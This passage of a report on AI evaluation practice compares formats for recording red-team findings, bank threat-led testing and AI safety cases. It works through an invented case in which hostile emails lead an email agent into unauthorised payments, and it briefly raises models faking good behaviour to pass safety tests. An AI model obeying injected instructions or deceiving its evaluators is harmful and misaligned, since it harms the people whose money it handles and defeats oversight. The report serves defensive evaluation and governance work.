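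STREAM measures how well developers report a test, not how good the test was. Its first version also leaves out red teaming, although McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to be useful there. NAAIMES (2026), a more recent international best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, has a similar gap because it concentrates on existing automated evaluations. Neither document covers red teaming in which a person spends six hours adapting an attack.

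### How the formats compare

| Question | Kaur's template | FLARE-AI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Only through the relative cost of a mistaken release | Severity and types of harm, for individuals and society | Highest test score and the related threat, but not the consequences |
| Attacker's effort and access | Type of attack, but not hours or access | Access, but not hours | Tools, computing limits and effort spent on bypassing safeguards |
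| Response to a fix | No field | A status such as "remediated", but no retest | Results under different safeguards, but not before and after a repair |
| Uncertainty | Exact counts, upper limits and dependence | Optional statistics | Confidence intervals, number of runs and agreement between graders |
| What nobody tested | Unfamiliar attacks, differences from real use, and failures too rare to measure | No field | Limits on the test's relevance, and whether testers tried other conditions |

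The formats are weakest at describing how a system responds to a fix, because they mostly describe the system at one moment. This is a serious gap for compliance, where a finding usually ends up marked "open" or "closed". A report that combined the formats in full would have up to 80 entries and still leave this gap.

FLARE-AI has had the most direct testing with users. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the designers then fixed problems such as ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options. Five people graded two model reports using a near-final draft of STREAM, and McCaslin and colleagues clarified the wording in response. The DEF CON participants used a simpler flaw report under real conditions. Kaur's template is only a proposal.

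None of these trials tested whether a better record leads to a better decision. Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effects on reporting rates and triage speed to future research.

### The email agent on one page

A company could take the most useful parts of each format and still keep its control numbers. This invented record covers the email agent after the engineers have retrained it, but before anyone has run new campaigns:

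| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | A tester who adapted over six hours obtained an unauthorised payment in four of five campaigns. |
| System | Email agent, version 3.2, with access to the customer mailbox and the payment system |
| Worst outcome | A payment of up to $50,000, with no limit on repeats. Twenty payments would reach $1 million. |
| Attacker's access | Anyone who can email the company. The tester saw the agent's replies, but not its code or instructions. |
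| Attacker's effort | Six hours by one experienced tester, who changed tactics after each refusal. The log includes the failed attempts. |
| Counts and uncertainty | Adaptive campaigns: 4 of 5 succeeded (95% interval: 28% to 99%). Fixed tests: 1 payment and 2 disclosed names in 400 emails. |
| Fix and retest | Engineers retrained the agent on the successful emails. Replays of those emails: no payments in 100 attempts. Fresh campaigns: not yet run. |
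| Not tested | Attachments, languages other than English, attacks spread over several weeks, and testers who know about the retraining |
| Controls | Evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2.4 (the company tests the agent). Evidence against AIUC-1 D003 (unsafe use of tools) and A006 (leaks of personal data). Impact recorded under NIST Map 5.1. |
| Decision | The finance director has suspended the agent's access to payments. The finding stays open until five fresh campaigns have failed. |

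An analyst can still copy the control numbers into a dashboard. A.6.2.4 may stay green, because the company did test the agent and met its own criterion, but D003 turns red, which gives a reader a reason to open the record. The dashboard can show this difference only because the controls row states whether the evidence supports or contradicts each control.

The decision row gives the person who receives the record something to approve or challenge. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's ISED, similarly advises evaluators to state the intent of a test and the context of use it should inform.

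If five new campaigns later fail, the company can add that result to the retest row, using the entries from Kaur's template. It should keep the original four successes, since the five failures would mean little without them.

The record leaves out most of Kaur's statistics and all of the attack's wording, which belong in attachments. Nobody has tested this format, and a company might find that its managers need fewer or different rows.

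### What it costs to keep better records

Kaur argues that a laboratory already has all the data the template needs when it runs the evaluation. That is true of the counts and the upper limit, which take minutes to write down, but less true of some other fields. Someone has to run an attack on a system known to be unsafe to learn how often it works there, and measuring resistance to unfamiliar attacks takes further tests. A developer that filled in all 22 fields for ten types of harm would have 220 entries for each model.

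The full template therefore makes most sense when a company wants to use a clean result to justify releasing something that could do serious damage. For ordinary findings, the one-page record should be enough. The tester already knows much of what goes in it when testing ends, such as how long the attack took and what they did not try. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for STREAM, they similarly found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

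Reading the records also takes time. The DEF CON panel likened reviewing each of its 200 submissions to a small peer review, so it gave a full review only to reports that had passed quicker checks. A company could do the same with its findings, as long as the quick check includes the worst outcome. A reviewer who checks only the category could send the unauthorised payment to the back of the queue with every other prompt injection.

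### The risk of false precision

More numbers can make a record look more certain than it is. The earlier estimate that five failed campaigns would cut the odds that the old weakness remains by a factor of about 1,800 depended on the attack succeeding 80 percent of the time against the unrepaired agent. But four successes in five campaigns are also compatible with a true rate of 28 percent. At that rate, five failures would cut the odds only about threefold.

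Recording "1,800" alone would be worse than giving no figure. The company should either give the range or report only the counts. Kaur suggests a cautious way to handle one of the unknowns. If testers can't measure how often an attack succeeds against acceptable systems, they can use an upper limit for that rate, which makes the clean result weaker evidence.

A report should describe severity in terms of the damage that could result. Someone can check a limit such as "up to $50,000 per payment" against the payment system, but a score such as "severity 8.7" depends mostly on the scoring method. When nobody can estimate the damage, the report should describe the worst plausible outcome in a sentence rather than invent a number.

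Plain words are also the best way to record what nobody tested. In the survey of dashboard users described earlier, fewer than half agreed that they understood what the score did not represent. A wider confidence interval wouldn't have helped them, because an interval covers only random variation in the tests that took place, not attachments or languages the testers never tried.

### Legal exposure

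A company's lawyers may object to a document stating that anyone with an email account can obtain $50,000, because if a thief later did so, the victims' lawyers could use the document against the company. This legal risk is real, and it probably explains some of the vague wording in compliance registers.

But a vague record gives the company limited protection. The transcript and the tester's messages usually still exist, and a court may be able to order the company to hand them over. The one-page record also shows that the company understood the danger and suspended payments, which should look better than a green tick beside "prompt injection". The legal risks and benefits of a detailed record will vary by country and by case, so it makes sense for lawyers to help design the form, but they should not decide how severe a finding was.

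The risk for outside researchers is different, because a company could accuse them of breaking the law or its terms of service. Longpre and colleagues say "safe harbor" protections for people who test systems in good faith are essential, and acknowledge that a reporting form does not settle questions of liability.

In a few cases, the evidence is illegal to possess. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example, and it can be illegal even when a model generated it. FLARE-AI blocks the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Few of the 12 systems in the comparison gave any guidance on this. A company needs a rule for handling this material before testing begins, because a tester told to keep full logs could store something illegal.

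### Keeping attack details from attackers

The most serious objection to a detailed record is that it could help someone repeat the attack. The usual answer is tiered access, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, divides information from biological tests into three tiers. The right-hand column applies the same idea to the email agent.

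| Who receives it | Guidance for biological tests | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Methods in outline, main findings and limitations | The worst outcome, the success counts and what nobody tested, once payments are suspended |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Detailed methods and analysis | The type of attack and how the tester adapted it |
| Those responsible for fixing the problem | Specific vulnerabilities | The emails and the full log |

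The tiers can change over time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a specific vulnerability more widely after the developer has patched it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A patch that blocks only the original emails shouldn't count, because publishing those emails would give attackers a starting point for new ones.

Some of the experts behind the brief argue for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because the public needs more evidence to check such a claim and, if it is true, attackers have less to exploit. By the same logic, a company should be able to publish most of Kaur's template for a clean result, including the counts, the upper limit and the known-unsafe comparison. It could still withhold the prompts.

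Outsiders can also check some of what stays private. Under STREAM, a developer loses no marks for omitting sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. SecureBio, which independently assesses models before release, has gone further by publishing its own reports, including one on GPT-5.5.

Under tiered access, the organisation with the most to hide often decides what goes in each tier. The Frontier Model Forum's members are themselves developers. An outside statement helps only if its author saw enough of the evidence and was free to criticise it, so the statement should describe what access the author had.

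Most of the information lost in compliance records isn't dangerous to share. A thief learns very little from "six hours, four of five campaigns, up to $50,000" except that an attack is possible. That could be enough to attract a thief while the agent can still make payments, so the company should suspend the agent's access first. It can then give the figures to its auditor and customers, and share the emails only with the engineers who need them.

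## How can test results reach decision-makers without a checklist?

Auditors and customers who receive detailed figures still have to decide what to do about them. Two established practices, both of which began outside AI, give decision-makers this kind of evidence without first reducing it to a list of controls. In threat-led penetration testing, financial regulators arrange for hired testers to attack banks' live systems, and then read the reports. In a safety case, a developer sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

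### Live attacks on banks

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have used a testing programme called CBEST since 2014. In his launch speech, the Bank's Andrew Gracie said the results should give "a direct readout" of a firm's ability to withstand cyber-attacks, according to Private Banker International. The European Central Bank's counterpart is the *TIBER-EU framework* (2025). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the most significant banks to undergo this kind of test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

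The detailed DORA rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows TIBER-EU closely. A test goes through these steps:

1. An outside firm studies who might attack the bank and how, and proposes scenarios. The bank chooses at least three.
2. Testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test.
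3. The testers and the bank's defenders each write a report.
4. The two teams go through the attack together, step by step. The rules call this a "replay", but its purpose is to learn from the attack, not to check a repair.
5. The bank writes a summary and a remediation plan.
6. The supervising authority issues an attestation.

| Document | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Threat intelligence report | Likely attackers, their motives, and complete attack scenarios |
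| Testers' report | Targets reached and missed, methods that worked and failed, help received, and how critical each finding is |
| Defenders' report | The steps they detected, with log entries |
| Summary | Attack routes, targets reached and missed, detections, help received, criticality and root causes |
| Remediation plan | Each shortcoming, its cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible, and the risk of not repairing it |
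| Attestation | Dates, functions tested, length of the attack, and documents the authority examined |

The testers' report keeps much of what a control entry loses, including the failed attempts. It also records any "leg-up", which is help from the control team when the testers get stuck. Suppose the email agent belonged to a bank whose spam filter blocked every hostile email. The control team could place one in the mailbox. The report would then show that the agent made the payment and that the testers needed help to reach the agent.

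Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, testers give an opinion on what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. This is useful because real attackers may have months to prepare. The regulator reviews the weaknesses and comments on the repair plan, but CBEST has no pass mark.

The attestation, by contrast, contains no results. The model wording in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) confirms that the bank took part and that the test followed the rules. A bank whose testers reached every target could therefore receive much the same attestation as one whose testers reached none. The authority can also issue the attestation before the bank has repaired anything, because it only needs to approve the summary and the plan. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar problem, but here the authority supervising the bank has received the reports behind the attestation.

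The rules are weaker once a repair is made. The plan doesn't have to include a new attack on the repaired system, and the next compulsory test may be three years away. CBEST regulators track repairs for six to 12 months or longer, but a bank could presumably complete its plan without anyone attacking the system again.

### What recent CBEST tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The weaknesses were often basic, such as unpatched systems, passwords stored in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little to check who was calling. The review warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place, and urges firms to check that their repairs work.

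Firms also scored themselves on how well they manage threat intelligence, and on average they beat their targets in every area. Those scores don't measure a firm's defences, but someone who saw only the scores would be unlikely to guess that testers had succeeded 469 times.

The published review also omits the number of failed tactics and the number of tests in which the attackers reached their main targets. Like an attack success rate, the total doesn't reflect severity, though the regulators have the individual reports.

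American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators saying their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. This is a reason not to assume that a good report leads to a lasting fix, though it doesn't prove the tests are useless, because regulators test different firms each year.

Threat-led tests are also poor evidence about rare failures. CBEST scenarios focus on what is probable, not on everything theoretically possible, and the ECB calls TIBER tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". If testers failed in three scenarios and someone treated these as independent trials of one attack, the upper limit on that attack's success rate would still be 63 percent.

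### From hours of attack to an estimate of harm

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this reactor is safe to operate", and breaks it into smaller claims that people can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in the UK to the nuclear industry in 1965.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply the method to a hypothetical AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the added risk stays below a chosen threshold. The argument works like this:

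1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-team members try to get those requests answered. Each person's results form a curve that relates the time they spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.
3. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, then combines and extrapolates the curves.
4. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage a success would do.
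5. The developer calculates how far the safeguards slow these people down, and therefore how much risk remains.

The risk in each situation is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The developer calculates this with the protected assistant and with no assistant, then subtracts the second figure from the first. (The paper's equation for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, apparently a misprint.)

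The red team's measurements enter through p(t). If a novice can make Q requests a week to an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) weeks, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, the novice makes the same progress but takes longer. Suppose 100 people try each year, of whom 90 give up after 10 weeks and 10 after 30 weeks. Safeguards take up two-thirds of an attacker's time, so 30 weeks with the protected assistant are worth 10 weeks with the unprotected one. With invented chances of success, the results are:

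| | Chance after 10 weeks | Chance after 30 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Unprotected assistant | 2% | 6% | 2.4 |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.2 |

The protected assistant adds 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. If each success would kill 100 people, that is ten expected deaths a year, and a regulator can ask whether this is acceptable. The calculation includes severity as D and the attacker's effort as E(r), so changing either one changes the answer, while a control marked "met" would usually stay the same.

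### The weakest inputs

The estimate is only as good as its inputs, and red teams can measure only some of them. The table changes one assumption at a time in the invented example:

| Change | Added successes per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| 20 people persist for 30 weeks instead of 10 | 0.20 |
| The assistant attracts another 100 people to try | 0.30 |
| Attackers need half as long to evade the safeguards | 0.65 |

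The last row assumes that the unprotected assistant gives a 0.5 percent chance of success after five weeks and 3 percent after 15. If the developer had set its limit at 0.25, it would release the assistant in the first two cases but not the other two.

The red team helps with the last row. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the novices, earn large payments for success, own no shares in the developer, and can use any jailbreak they find online. These conditions are sensible, but the time needed could still fall sharply when someone publishes a new method.

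The second and third rows depend on human behaviour that no attack on the model can measure. Clymer and colleagues assume the number of attempts is fixed, although a helpful assistant might encourage more people to try. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and say developers can compensate with cautious estimates. In four places, the finished safety case lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence. If an expert is wrong about the number of attempts by a factor of ten, the resulting estimate is wrong by the same factor.

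The argument also assumes that no other route to harm matters, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues base the second assumption partly on their judgement that language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That judgement applied to the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to make it again for each new model.

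The developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so correcting the deployment within a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow if someone could cause the harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases unsolved. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

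Even so, the uncertainty is easy to find. A critic who thinks 200 people will try can change one number and recalculate the result, which is usually impossible with a green tick on a dashboard.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Engineers in other industries develop a safety case throughout a system's life, starting with its design. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have found no unacceptable problem. Feakins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft engine, which is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Testing is only one part of the argument that the engine is safe.

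*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the related criticism that starting from the desired conclusion makes it easier to overlook a hazard. It contrasts this with ordinary safety engineering, where people list the hazards first and then argue that they have dealt with each one.

A poor safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic document that merely confirms a decision someone has already made. They discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply is persuasive as a description of good practice, but a developer facing a launch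 date could still write a poor safety case.

### How they compare with control mapping

| | Control mapping | Threat-led test | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low once the company has set it up | High: 9 to 12 months for an average CBEST | High: continuing red-team work and expert estimates |
| Comparing firms | Easy, but firms set different criteria | Hard, because scenarios and help differ | Possible if firms use the same unit of harm, but their assumptions differ |
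| Expertise the reader needs | Little | Cybersecurity and knowledge of the firm | Security, statistics and knowledge of the harm |
| Room for motivated argument | Choice of labels and pass marks | Choice of scope and pressure on testers | Choice of assumptions and of which risks to include |

Control mapping is cheaper and more convenient. A company with 50 low-risk AI tools can't spend nine months attacking each one. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a commentator who calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wants companies to combine them with automated testing of controls.

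Threat-led testing has the strongest protections against motivated argument. The bank pays the testers, which gives them a reason to please it, but CBEST requires them to tell the regulator if they suspect manipulation. The guide's examples include leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning the security team and altering the final report. The regulator also reviews the scope and the scenarios before the attack.

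A safety case has no such protection unless someone outside the developer can challenge it. One proposal is to read it alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Giving an independent reviewer access to the evidence and the calculation seems simpler.

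### Regulators and developers turn to AI

In November 2026, the Bank of England announced that its 2027 operational resilience stress test would include threats from advanced AI (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). It is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents. The same month, UK regulators warned in a set of non-binding practices that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and an attack (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

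Both initiatives are mainly about attackers who use AI, not about testing a bank's own AI systems. But a threat-led test could include an AI agent that supports one of the bank's critical functions. The EU rules let one scenario explore a possible future threat, so a bank could use that scenario to test how an agent that makes payments responds to hidden instructions.

Test results could reach decision-makers too late. Under the EU rules, the remediation plan can arrive more than 18 weeks after the attack ends, although the bank may fix critical flaws sooner. If the supplier releases a new model every 12 weeks, the plan could describe a model the bank no longer uses. Findings about parts of the system that change less often, such as who has to approve a payment, would stay useful for longer.

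Some developers have adopted the idea of safety cases. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind set out a plan to justify deployments by showing either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards control it. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, but in March 2026 Feakins and colleagues still described the field as nascent. Even if a developer commits to writing safety cases, outsiders may not be able to check them.

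### Keeping the control list as an index

A company can use these documents alongside a control list. The 2025 CBEST review describes each weakness in a sentence or two and adds a code from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so readers can look up relevant guidance. It calls the mapping "indicative rather than comprehensive". The code PR.AT-01, for example, appears beside two weaknesses, staff falling for phishing and staff leaving passwords in shared files, which readers can tell apart by their descriptions.

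The index can also end up replacing the findings. Open Security Architecture's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Penetration Testing* divides CBEST into clauses, including "Red Team Execution", with a column for NIST controls. That may help a bank prepare, but if someone turned the clauses into a scorecard, a bank could tick "Red Team Execution" regardless of what its testers found.

For the email agent, each control entry would link to the testers' report and, if the company had written one, the safety case. The auditor would then have to do more than check that the links work:

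- **Trace in both directions.** An auditor who starts from the control list will see only the findings someone has linked to it. Starting from the worst outcomes in the testers' report would reveal any that are missing.
- **Choose the sample by severity.** If three of 300 findings are severe, a random sample of 20 will miss all three about 81 percent of the time.
- **Read beyond the summary.** CBEST firms remove technical details from reports before sharing them with the regulator. An auditor may need to see those details at the company's office to judge whether a repair covers the whole attack.
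- **Recalculate the safety case.** The auditor should replace doubtful estimates with worse ones and report which changes push the risk over the limit.
- **List the documents examined.** DORA attestations already do this. A customer could then see whether the auditor had read the attack report or only the control list.

This takes people who understand attacks and management systems, and few auditors are likely to be experts in both. Auditors could bring in a specialist, as CBEST regulators do. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes regulatory teams that include supervisors and cyber specialists.

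The extra work would make audits cost more, so it makes sense to reserve it for systems that could do serious harm. The EU similarly requires threat-led tests only of financial firms whose importance and risk justify them. An AI tool that only suggests meeting times could keep an ordinary control entry, but the email agent would need the fuller audit before the company restored its access to payments.
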